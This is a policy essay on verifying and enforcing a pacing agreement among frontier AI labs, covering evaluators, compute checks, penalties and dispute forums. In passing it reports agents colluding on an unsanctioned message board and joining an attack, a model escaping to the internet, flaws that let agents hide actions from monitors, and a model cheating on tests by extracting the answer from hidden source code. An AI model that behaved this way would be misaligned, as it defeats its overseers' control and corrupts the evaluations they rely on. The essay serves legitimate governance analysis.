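METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was an early test of what an outsider could do with access. METR published its findings on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. It reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to work out how their test was scored, whereas OpenAI had said they were looking for solutions to it.

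Access therefore let METR correct the company's account as well as confirm it. But Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, so METR did not have to discover it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that a lawsuit by the state of California describes the break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control at OpenAI. An investigator whom a company invites to study one incident may never hear of the others.

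METR's work at Anthropic from August to October came closer to checking a promise about pace. METR set out to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). With the same staffing at each company, continuously monitoring all five frontier developers would take only about a dozen people if they studied a single question.

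METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. It also published two facts that a pacing agreement could use. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and it gave the approximate months in which Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* notes. A monitor would need such dates to enforce Amodei's waiting period.

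METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. His concern is reasonable, because a monitor that taught rivals to speed up would defeat the purpose of a pacing agreement. METR dealt with the redactions by listing in a table the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see which conclusions they have to take on trust.

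### Periodic audits

An audit compares a company's practices with a standard at set intervals. It costs less than permanent evaluators and exposes secrets to fewer people for less time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Miles Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers can tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. They range from a time-limited audit of particular systems at the first level to continuous verification at the fourth, which would still work if the developer tried to deceive the auditors. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

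A pacing agreement would need something close to the top level. In an ordinary audit, auditors can assume that most documents are genuine, but a company that secretly broke a cap on training would have a strong reason to falsify its documents.

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Even if an annual audit caught every breach, a company that began cheating the day after one could go undetected for four quarters. In the earlier two-company example, the longest tolerable delay was two quarters if the race might end at any time. Unannounced visits between audits would shorten the delay at little cost.

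Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature. Companies rarely make standardised safety claims that anyone could prove false, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Like the AI Futures Project's doubts about approving models one at a time, her objection applies much less to a cap on computing power or a fixed waiting period.

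### A body that releases only the answer

Developers could send their figures to a neutral body that tells the others only whether each company passed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a partial precedent. Four rivals, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gave METR non-public information, including access to their most capable internal models. Each company got a private report, and METR published a joint one that none of them could veto. However, the exercise concerned misaligned agents, not compliance with an agreement.

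If developers want only a combined figure, they can calculate it without showing their data to anybody. Suppose three companies used 4, 7 and 5 units of computing power last quarter. The first picks a secret random number, say 62, adds its own 4 and passes 66 to the second. The second adds 7 and passes on 73. The third adds 5 and returns 78 to the first, which subtracts 62 and announces a total of 16. In 2017, more than a hundred Boston employers used a more secure version of this method to measure the pay gap between men and women without revealing their payrolls.

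Revealing only the total protects a hundred employers better than three AI companies, because any two of the three could together subtract their own figures from the total and work out the third company's. A total also doesn't show which company broke a limit, so a pass or fail result for each company is more useful for enforcement.

A yes-or-no answer can still leak information if others may choose the question. Someone who can ask whether a training run exceeded one limit, then another, can halve the range of possible sizes with each question. Ten well-chosen questions would narrow that range to about a thousandth of its original width. The agreement should therefore fix the limit and the dates of the checks in advance.

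A pass-or-fail result also hides near misses. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of its report, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. A third category for companies close to a limit would warn the others without giving them the number.

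Inspectors can also read the records on the developer's premises and take away only their conclusions. OpenAI's assessors work in a secure on-site environment and, among other rules, must disclose conflicts of interest and observe cooling-off periods. This arrangement prevents copying, but inspectors can still remember what they read, so a neutral body should employ its own inspectors, as FINRA does.

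Any body that collects secrets from every developer also becomes an attractive target for thieves. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) discloses that attackers stole a key to publicly available models in March, and in May tried to reach internal data through a part of METR's system that it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. Leaving the records with the developers would reduce what a successful attacker could take.

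### Employees who report a breach

Employees can reveal an undeclared training run, which inspectors of declared runs might miss. In the earlier example, a run known to 100 people had a 63 per cent chance of exposure. If fear of dismissal halved each person's 1 per cent chance of revealing it, the chance of exposure would fall to 39 per cent.

Such fear already exists. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account. Whoever is right, employees who are unsure whether they may talk to evaluators will report less.

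A pacing agreement could name one confidential recipient for reports of violations, such as the embedded evaluators, and have every developer promise in writing not to punish anyone for reporting to it in good faith. If someone reported a secret training run, the recipient could then look for the run itself without revealing who had reported it. Protecting the reporter's identity matters more for a secret run than for a public accident, because only a few people may know about the run and the company could easily guess which of them had talked.

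### Checking a limit on computing power

Technical checks usually start with computing power because large training runs need thousands of physical chips. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agreement forbids any training run of more than 6 × 10²⁶ operations. A developer has 100,000 chips, each capable of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. It declares that 60,000 of them trained its new model for 100 days while the others served customers.

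The size of the run is

C = n × r × u × T,

where n is the number of chips, r is each chip's top speed, u is the share of that speed the chips actually achieve, and T is the time in seconds. If u is 40 per cent, C is 60,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million, or about 5.2 × 10²⁶. The run is under the limit. Inspectors could check this in five steps:

1. They count the chips and compare the count with the supplier's sales records.
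2. Meters record the chips' electricity use and network traffic. Chips that train one large model together exchange data constantly, so the pattern helps distinguish training from other work.
3. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model and gives the inspectors a "hash" of each copy. This is a short code that reveals practically nothing about the file but no longer matches if anyone alters it.
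4. Afterwards, the inspectors pick some of the intervals between copies at random. A machine that they have examined, and that has no connection to the outside, repeats the training for those intervals in the developer's building. It tells them only whether the results match and how many operations the work took.
5. The inspectors tell the other developers that the run was under the limit.

Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposed a scheme along these lines in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* Checking intervals at random keeps the extra computation small. If 5 per cent of the intervals were false, repeating 60 of them would give a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. In a run with 10,000 intervals, that would add only 0.6 per cent to the computation. The inspectors learn the size of the run, but the training code and data never leave the building, and rivals are told only the result.

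The run would still have broken the limit if the chips achieved more than about 46 per cent of their top speed instead of 40, so the inspectors have to measure u rather than take the developer's word for it. It would also have broken the limit if 10,000 of the chips supposedly serving customers were helping with training. Repeated runs on the same kind of chip can differ slightly, so the inspectors have to accept close matches.

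Inspectors who visit a developer's building would not find chips that the developer rented elsewhere. The developers would also need to agree on what counts as one training run, or a company could train a model up to the computing limit, rename it and continue. Even a perfect check of computing power would not measure capability, which can rise through better algorithms.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) recommend combining six largely independent layers of checks, including security features inside chips, separate devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. If each layer had a 40 per cent chance of catching a breach and the layers failed independently, at least one would catch it about 95 per cent of the time. They were writing about agreements between states, and they warned that many of the technologies had yet to be built or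 tested against determined cheats.

### Signed statements and mathematical proofs

Some modern chips can sign a statement about their identity and the software they have loaded, which engineers call attestation. The chip signs with a secret key that the manufacturer put inside it, and an outsider can verify the signature without seeing the data the chip is processing. If inspectors had approved a program that counted operations, attestation could show that the chips were running that program and not an altered version.

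The slowdown depends on how much else the chip must protect. The same chips can encrypt everything that leaves them. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek et al., 2025) found that running language models in this protected mode on Nvidia's H100 chips reduced output by 4 to 8 per cent. Training slows down more because the chips must constantly exchange encrypted data. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang et al., 2025) found that with only four chips, each training step took eight times as long on average and up to 41.6 times as long in the worst case. Nvidia says its newer Blackwell chips protect these connections with almost no loss of speed. A simple signed counter would need much less encryption than full protection.

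A more basic problem is that the developer has the chips in its own building. In 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and elsewhere showed that people with physical access to a server could extract attestation keys from some widely used processors. Attestation would therefore work best alongside seals, cameras and surprise visits. At present it is more useful for catching careless breaches than for verifying the claims of a company willing to attack its own machines.

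A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince others that it carried out a calculation correctly, without showing them the inputs or requiring them to trust the hardware. In principle, a developer could prove that a particular model came from a training process that stayed within the limit, while keeping the model, data and code secret.

Such proofs are far too slow for practical use. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024) reported taking 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image-recognition model with 10 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Frontier models are many thousands of times larger, and training them takes a great many steps. Proving what a finished model did is easier but still slow. *zkPyTorch* (Xie and colleagues, 2025) reported about 150 seconds for each word or part of a word produced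 by a language model with 8 billion parameters. Even a valid proof about one model cannot show that the developer did not secretly train another.

### Who chooses and pays the monitor?

A monitor with perfect access may still keep quiet about violations if the company it watches can replace it. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with a high potential to pollute must have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. Traditionally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

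Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative. They randomly put 233 of 473 factories under new rules for two years, while the rest stayed under the old rules. Under the new rules, auditors were assigned to factories at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

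Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully when the factory was not their client.

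The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how much emissions vary between factories, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The experiment introduced its changes together, and the central fee was higher than the usual price, so the separate effects of random assignment and central payment are unknown.

AI evaluators depend on developers in several ways. METR accepts no payment from Anthropic for its assessments, but it needs access and uses free computing credits. Accenture, which also evaluates Anthropic, has closer ties. Anthropic pays it directly for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. This is in tension with Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which says evaluators need financial independence.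 A group of evaluators has published an open letter against such commercial ties. Goodfire, which now examines OpenAI's models, reportedly turned down an offer of more than $5 billion from OpenAI. That suggests some independence, though few evaluators will receive such an offer.

METR has criticized Anthropic even though it depends on the company for access. In May, METR (2026) said that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, it agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic, however, wanted credit for openness. An evaluator that accused a developer of breaking a pacing agreement could harm the developer far more, and might not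 be invited back.

Under a remedy based on the Gujarat rules, every developer would pay into a common fund in proportion to its spending on AI research. A body that no developer controlled would assign evaluators at random from an approved list, and a developer could reject one only by stating a conflict of interest. Evaluators would rotate on a fixed schedule, so they would not lose future work by displeasing a developer. A second team would repeat a sample of the checks.

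Random assignment needs enough qualified evaluators to choose from. METR already works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but only a handful of other groups have similar experience. Checks that depend on judgement would also be harder to repeat than the chimney readings in Gujarat, because a second evaluator may honestly disagree with the first about whether a model is dangerous. Chip counts and operation logs are easier to recheck, which is another reason for the developers to start with a limit on computing power. The planned Standards Authority already intends to accredit auditors, so it could run the fund and the random assignment, but its founders would first have to give up choosing their own auditors.

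## What penalties could a few rivals apply to one another?

The White House Accord has no penalties, and its wording would leave little to penalise. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* is by a former negotiator for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments. It points out that any government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement, since nobody can prove a breach of a term that relies on them. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. A penalty needs a rule clear enough that a breach can be proved, such as a duty to report computing use by the tenth of each month.

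### A ladder of ten steps

If the developers had such rules, they could match penalties to breaches roughly as follows.

| Step | Breach it suits | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Private notice | A late or incomplete report | A little staff time |
| 2. Deadline to repair | A broken meter or missing log | The cost of the repair |
| 3. More frequent inspection | A missed deadline, or records that do not match | Time, and opportunities to hide something |
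| 4. Disclosure to members | Repeated lapses | Its rivals' trust |
| 5. Public disclosure | Refusing or misleading an inspector | Standing with customers, staff and officials |
| 6. Loss of shared information | Misusing rivals' information or withholding its own | Access to members' research and incident reports |
| 7. Forfeit of a deposit | A confirmed breach of the main limit, such as a training run over the cap | Money |
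| 8. Release of the others from their obligations | A large breach that the company will not undo | The advantage it gained |
| 9. Expulsion | Repeated or concealed breaches of the main limit | Membership and whatever depends on it |
| 10. Referral to government | A possible crime, or a breach the members cannot contain | Control over what happens next |

Penalties for a serious breach would start at a higher step, so a company that conducted a secret training run would lose its deposit even if it had never filed a late report. Anything that endangers the public should be reported to the government immediately, whatever step the company has reached. A company at step 6 should still receive urgent security warnings, because its customers would suffer without them.

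The members should publish the scale in advance, as FINRA does with its guidelines. They could also let a company's record determine how closely inspectors watch it. Mengesha's proposed register of emergency plans would work similarly, with a regularly updated score affecting how intensively auditors examine each company.

### Why start low?

Honest mistakes are common. If expulsion had been the only penalty for a lapse like Anthropic's missing biological filters, the company would have had a strong reason to keep quiet about it. Small penalties give companies less reason to hide a mistake, and the farmers and villagers Ostrom studied kept most people honest with small penalties.

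Severe penalties also tend to go unused. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Credit Suisse. The Swiss bank regulator used many of its broad powers and expressed concerns for years, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. Five AI developers would find severe penalties even harder to impose. Expelling Google would probably end the agreement, so nobody would believe a threat to expel it over a late report.

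The early steps also help distinguish mistakes from cheating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 of every 100 missing computing records are honest mistakes and five conceal a forbidden training run. After a private notice and a deadline, companies produce nine-tenths of the records that were missing by mistake and none of the other five. About 15 records are still missing, and five of them conceal a breach, so the chance that a missing record conceals one has risen from one in 20 to about one in three. That would justify an unannounced inspection but not yet an accusation.

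A single severe penalty also leaves a company that has broken a minor rule with nothing more to lose by breaking a major one.

But a ladder of penalties can also become a way to avoid ever imposing a serious one. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw on Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's theory of responsive regulation to argue that a warning has little force if companies know an order will never follow. They propose that a supervisor record its decisions not to act and that someone review them. In an AI agreement, the first few steps could be automatic. For example, if a company missed a repair deadline, inspections would double unless the monitor gave the members a written reason why they should not.

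### How large must a penalty be?

A company that expects to gain G from a breach, and has a probability p of getting caught, will find the breach unprofitable if the penalty F satisfies

F ≥ G / p.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forbidden training run would bring in $2 billion and that rivals have a 25 per cent chance of detecting it. To deter the run, the penalty must be at least $8 billion, because the company would pay it only one time in four. Doubling the chance of detection to 50 per cent halves the required penalty to $4 billion.

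This assumes that the company keeps its gain after getting caught. If it has to stop using the forbidden model and so loses the whole $2 billion, the required penalty falls to G(1 − p) / p. Members may also detect a breach but fail to agree on a punishment, so p has to be the chance of detection multiplied by the chance that they then act.

| Chance of detection | Chance that members then act | Penalty if the company keeps the gain | Penalty if it loses the gain |
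|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100% | $8bn | $6bn |
| 50% | 100% | $4bn | $2bn |
| 25% | 50% | $16bn | $14bn |
| 50% | 50% | $8bn | $6bn |

Doubling the chance of detecting a violation does not strengthen deterrence if members then become half as likely to punish it. Making a company give up what it gained from a violation helps most when detection is good, although its researchers will still remember what they learned from the forbidden model.

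Large penalties also make it risky for honest companies to join. If inspectors had a 2 per cent chance each year of wrongly finding an honest company guilty, an $8 billion penalty would cost that company $160 million a year on average. Spending on better inspection therefore does more good than raising the penalty, provided the inspectors don't also accuse more innocent companies.

### What would a court enforce?

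Rivals, unlike a government, can fine one another only if they have agreed in a contract what a breach will cost, and courts limit such clauses. American courts generally enforce a sum that is reasonable given the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it, but they refuse to enforce one that is unreasonably large. English law is more permissive, because since a 2015 UK Supreme Court ruling courts have asked whether the sum is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest in having the contract kept.

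These rules fit badly with the formula above because American contract law starts from the other side's loss, while the formula starts from the offender's gain and increases it to allow for undetected breaches. If the forbidden run cost each of four rivals $300 million in lost business, their combined loss would be $1.2 billion, and a court might well reject an $8 billion penalty clause. The danger to the public would probably not count towards the loss, because the public is not a party to the contract. Better detection would help here too, because it lowers the penalty the formula requires. The lowest figure in the table, $2 billion, is much closer to the loss the rivals could claim.

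No court will enforce a penalty for breaking an illegal agreement. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sees a considerable risk that American antitrust law would forbid a contract to pause development. A later section examines this problem.

### When is expulsion a boycott?

Competing firms have expelled one another in the past. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks settled payments through a shared clearing house. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how the clearing house examined members when rumours spread, published what it found, and suspended or expelled those that failed.

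An expelled AI developer could sue under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, claiming that its expulsion was a group boycott. *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) concerned a cooperative through which about 100 office-supply retailers bought their stock. In 1978 the members expelled Pacific without explanation, notice or a hearing. Pacific had received about $10,000 in rebates that year. It argued that it was expelled for also running a wholesale business, while the cooperative cited its failure to report a change of ownership.

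An appeals court found the expulsion automatically illegal because Pacific had no chance to defend itself. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, holding that the lack of a hearing did not determine whether the expulsion was legal. It reasoned that a cooperative needs reasonable rules and has to enforce them, so courts should normally weigh the harm an expulsion does to competition against its benefits. They can presume harm if the group has market power or exclusive access to something a company needs to compete.

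A body run by the leading AI developers would be much more likely to have market power than 100 stationers. Expulsion would deter a company only if it needed to belong, but that need would also make the expulsion look more like an illegal boycott. One of the boycotts the Court had condemned automatically denied a manufacturer a certificate its product needed. The AI body could reduce this risk by testing and certifying outsiders on the same terms as members, but expulsion would then be a weaker penalty.

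A law authorising the body to discipline its members would give it more protection from antitrust claims, but would not protect arbitrary treatment. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had made its members cut their private telephone lines to an outside broker without giving him a reason or a hearing. The Supreme Court held that the law letting the exchange regulate itself did not protect such unfair conduct.

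### Deposits and insurers

With a deposit, the members don't have to collect money from a company that has just broken the agreement. Each developer would pay in advance into an account held by a bank or another neutral third party, which would release the money only after an independent finding. The deposit should stay in the account until any notice period for leaving has ended.

Deposits should be proportional to each company's spending on AI, since a sum that Google would hardly notice could hurt a smaller rival. A $4 billion deposit would cost a company $240 million a year if investing the money in its own business would earn six percentage points more than the account pays. A bank guarantee might be cheaper.

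Forfeited money should not go to the other developers, because they would then profit from accusing one another. Paying it into a fund for safety research would remove that incentive, but it would make the payment look less like compensation for the members' loss. A court can also treat an excessive deposit as a penalty.

Insurers could add pressure. An insurer that covers a developer against lawsuits could demand the monitor's reports, as the nuclear industry's insurer does with INPO's, and charge more after a bad one. With its own money at risk, it would have less reason to overlook a problem than the developer's rivals, who might have similar problems themselves. But insurers care about the losses they might have to pay for, and a forbidden training run might not increase those at all. A catastrophe would exceed any policy's limit.

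### Should chip and cloud companies enforce the agreement?

Suppliers of computing power could impose the most forceful penalty, because a developer cannot train a large model without it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to make supervision a condition of doing business. They concede that this would bind only willing companies.

The legal risk is greater than with expulsion. According to the *Northwest* ruling, the boycotts that courts condemned automatically have generally involved firms cutting competitors off from suppliers or customers, or persuading or coercing others to do so. In *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores* (1959), a single shop complained that a rival store had got manufacturers and distributors to refuse to deal with it, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that one merchant's unimportance to the economy did not excuse a boycott. If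 five developers asked Nvidia to stop selling to a sixth, their conduct would be similar to that in *Klor's*. A cloud provider that independently decided to require safety inspections of all its customers would face less legal risk.

Suppliers are also poor judges of a breach, because several have a stake in the race. Google rents computing power to Anthropic and competes with it. Google also designs its own AI chips, so a refusal by Nvidia to sell chips would hurt it less than it would hurt a developer that depends on Nvidia. Suppliers may not want to enforce penalties, either. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic made computing deals worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, and few companies would readily turn away a customer of that size.

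Any cut-off should apply to new chips and to machines used for training. Switching off the computers that run existing models would punish hospitals and businesses that had done nothing wrong.

### What if one breach decides the race?

Graduated penalties would do little to deter a company that expects one secret training run to put it permanently ahead. Under the formula, a prize of $1 trillion with a 25 per cent chance of detection would require a penalty of $4 trillion, but a company cannot lose more than it is worth.

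One option is to penalize the procedural breaches that come before a forbidden run. To carry out such a run at a site that inspectors visit, a company would have to turn them away, disconnect a meter or falsify a log. Inspectors always know when a company has refused them entry, so the probability of detection, p, is 1, and the penalty needed to deter a refusal that would hide a $2 billion gain falls from $8 billion to $2 billion. Refusals can have innocent explanations, such as a security emergency, so the company should have a few days to admit a different inspector.

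Even if detection were certain, no deposit could outweigh a trillion-dollar prize. But if a company refuses an inspection, the other members gain time to respond. Suppose the forbidden run takes 100 days and begins just after a visit. With monthly inspections, the company refuses entry on about day 30. If it then has two weeks to admit another inspector, the other members know by day 44 that something is wrong, 56 days before the run ends. With quarterly inspections, they would not know until day 104, after the run had finished.

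The events at OpenAI in 2026 suggest that developers can have early signs of a problem and fail to use them. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. An agreement could avoid some of that delay by specifying which events trigger a response, so that developers can act before they work out what the events mean.

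The reply fails if the company uses a data centre that inspectors do not know about, or finds an algorithm that makes a large run unnecessary. It also fails if nobody can stop a company that no longer cares about getting caught. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft agreement between states, acknowledges that detecting covert violations does not prevent overt ones. Rival companies could use the 56 days to warn the government, but only the government could order the run to stop.

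### Punishing without restarting the race

Step 8 is tempting because rivals can always respond to a breach by speeding up their own development, without needing a court, deposit or supplier. But like the six-month suspension considered earlier, it would expose the public to an unrestrained race, perhaps on mere suspicion of a breach. The draft agreement between states anticipates that leaders may weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building the system themselves.

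The members could cut the next computing allowance of a developer that exceeds its limit, as fisheries managers sometimes deduct an overcatch from a boat's next quota. A developer that exceeded its limit by 10 units, for example, could lose 15. Total training would then fall after a breach instead of rising. This penalty works only on a company that intends to remain in the agreement, so it belongs just below release on the ladder of penalties.

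If the members do release one another from their commitments, they should limit the release. Each company would keep its tests and security measures, as it would under a clause for outsiders who come too close. It could match only the extra computing power its rival had used, and only until the rival gave up the advantage. Some members might find that too little to catch up.

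## Who would settle disputes, and how quickly?

Somebody has to decide that a company broke a rule before the members can take its deposit or cut its computing allowance. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". A commentary from the National University of Singapore complained that Anthropic had answered none of those questions. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that Anthropic also admits no institution yet has the authority and technical skill to decide when a model is too dangerous to build.

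### What would the members argue about?

The most obvious dispute is whether a model has crossed a threshold. Companies would also disagree about whether an incident was an accident, whether a secrecy claim was justified, when a pause could end, and whether the rules still suited the technology.

OpenAI's pause in September 2026 could have produced two of these disputes. It began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. If an agreement had required companies to keep such models offline, OpenAI could have called the episode an accident, and a rival could have replied that leaving the error in place broke the agreement. The members could avoid much of this argument by deciding beforehand whether a company is responsible for every escape or only for those that reasonable care would have prevented. The first rule is easier to apply but punishes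 even careful companies.

OpenAI then decided for itself when the pause was over. It had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its restricted systems, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the two groups had not verified the fixes. OpenAI may well have been right to resume, but any rivals that had paused alongside it would have wanted independent confirmation of the fixes.

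In the coordinated-pausing scheme described earlier, Alaga and Schuett consider letting each company decide when to resume, putting the question to a vote, or leaving it to a third party. They expect that if each company decides alone, the one whose model failed the test will want to restart later than the others.

Disputes over secrecy are just as likely. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk in METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol if the conclusion relied on non-public information. OpenAI's review did not lead METR to change its conclusions. But if a company and an evaluator did disagree about a redaction, they would need someone who could read the passage and decide.

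### Three time horizons for one model

The same report shows that it can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's 50 per cent time horizon for a model is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. If an agreement required a pause once a model reached 40 hours, a limit invented for this example, whether GPT-5.6 Sol had reached it would depend on how METR scored the tasks on which the model cheated.

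| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval | Over the 40-hour limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

Cheating here means exploiting flaws in the test or using forbidden methods. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic software.

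METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on other test results from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That is a sensible way for an expert to judge, but a company facing a costly pause would probably contest the conclusion.

Disputes could remain even after the parties agreed on a scoring method. Under METR's standard method, the model's central estimate would be below a 16-hour limit, but the top of its confidence interval would be above it. Cheating also lowers a model's score under this method, so a developer in a pacing agreement could stay under the limit because its model cheated.

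### Two scores on the same games

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two main results, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The difference comes mainly from the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other harness uses features designed by OpenAI to also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

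If the agreement triggered a pause at 80 per cent, OpenAI could cite the first result and its rivals could cite the second. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5 per cent at low reasoning effort, 59.3 per cent at the second-highest setting and 62.7 per cent at the highest, so whether it crossed a 60 per cent limit would also depend on which setting counted.

Both harnesses are defensible, because the Standard one treats every developer's model alike and the other is closer to how OpenAI's customers use Astra. ARC Prize now reports scores from both, but people still confuse them. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness.

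Companies will favour whichever testing method helps them. OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness understated GPT-5.6 Sol's ability. Its own settings raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. A company trying to avoid a pause would have good reason to defend the harness that gave the lower score.

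### Naming the test in advance

The members could prevent many of these disputes by settling the details of testing before anyone knows the result. The agreement would name the test version, the harness, the effort setting, the evaluator and a backup evaluator. It would also state whether the central estimate or the top of the interval counts. When a model cheats, the evaluator could close the loophole and repeat the task. Astra would then have had one official score, regardless of which score its developer preferred.

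A fixed test eventually becomes useless, though. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, so the suite can measure little about models that can handle tasks longer than that. Each threshold so needs an expiry date, and the members should agree on a replacement before then.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure he expects to stay informative for longer. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text kept out of its training. Lower scores are better. OpenAI's scores, on a logarithmic scale, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 more recently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks perplexity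 is a better guide than computing power alone, which misses gains in efficiency.

A perplexity limit would still lead to arguments. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 800, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,100. Their average errors per token are 0.80 and 0.73, so only the second would cross a limit of 0.75. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also says different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable. Pachocki agrees that comparison is difficult but thinks greater openness would help. Mint's *Explained* quotes him conceding that perplexity misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. He has not proposed a specific first limit.

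### How fast are the available forums?

Even a well-written rule will leave some disputes, and they have to be settled quickly. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates the release of GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November, 75 days after that of GPT-6 Astra. A ruling that took longer than that could concern a model its developer had already replaced.

| Forum | Time limits | Technical expertise | Confidentiality | Enforcement |
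|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing technical panel | Whatever the members agree | High | Private by agreement | As a contract |
| Binding expert determination | Set by contract, often about 30 days | High, on a narrow question | Private by agreement | As a contract, with little room for appeal |
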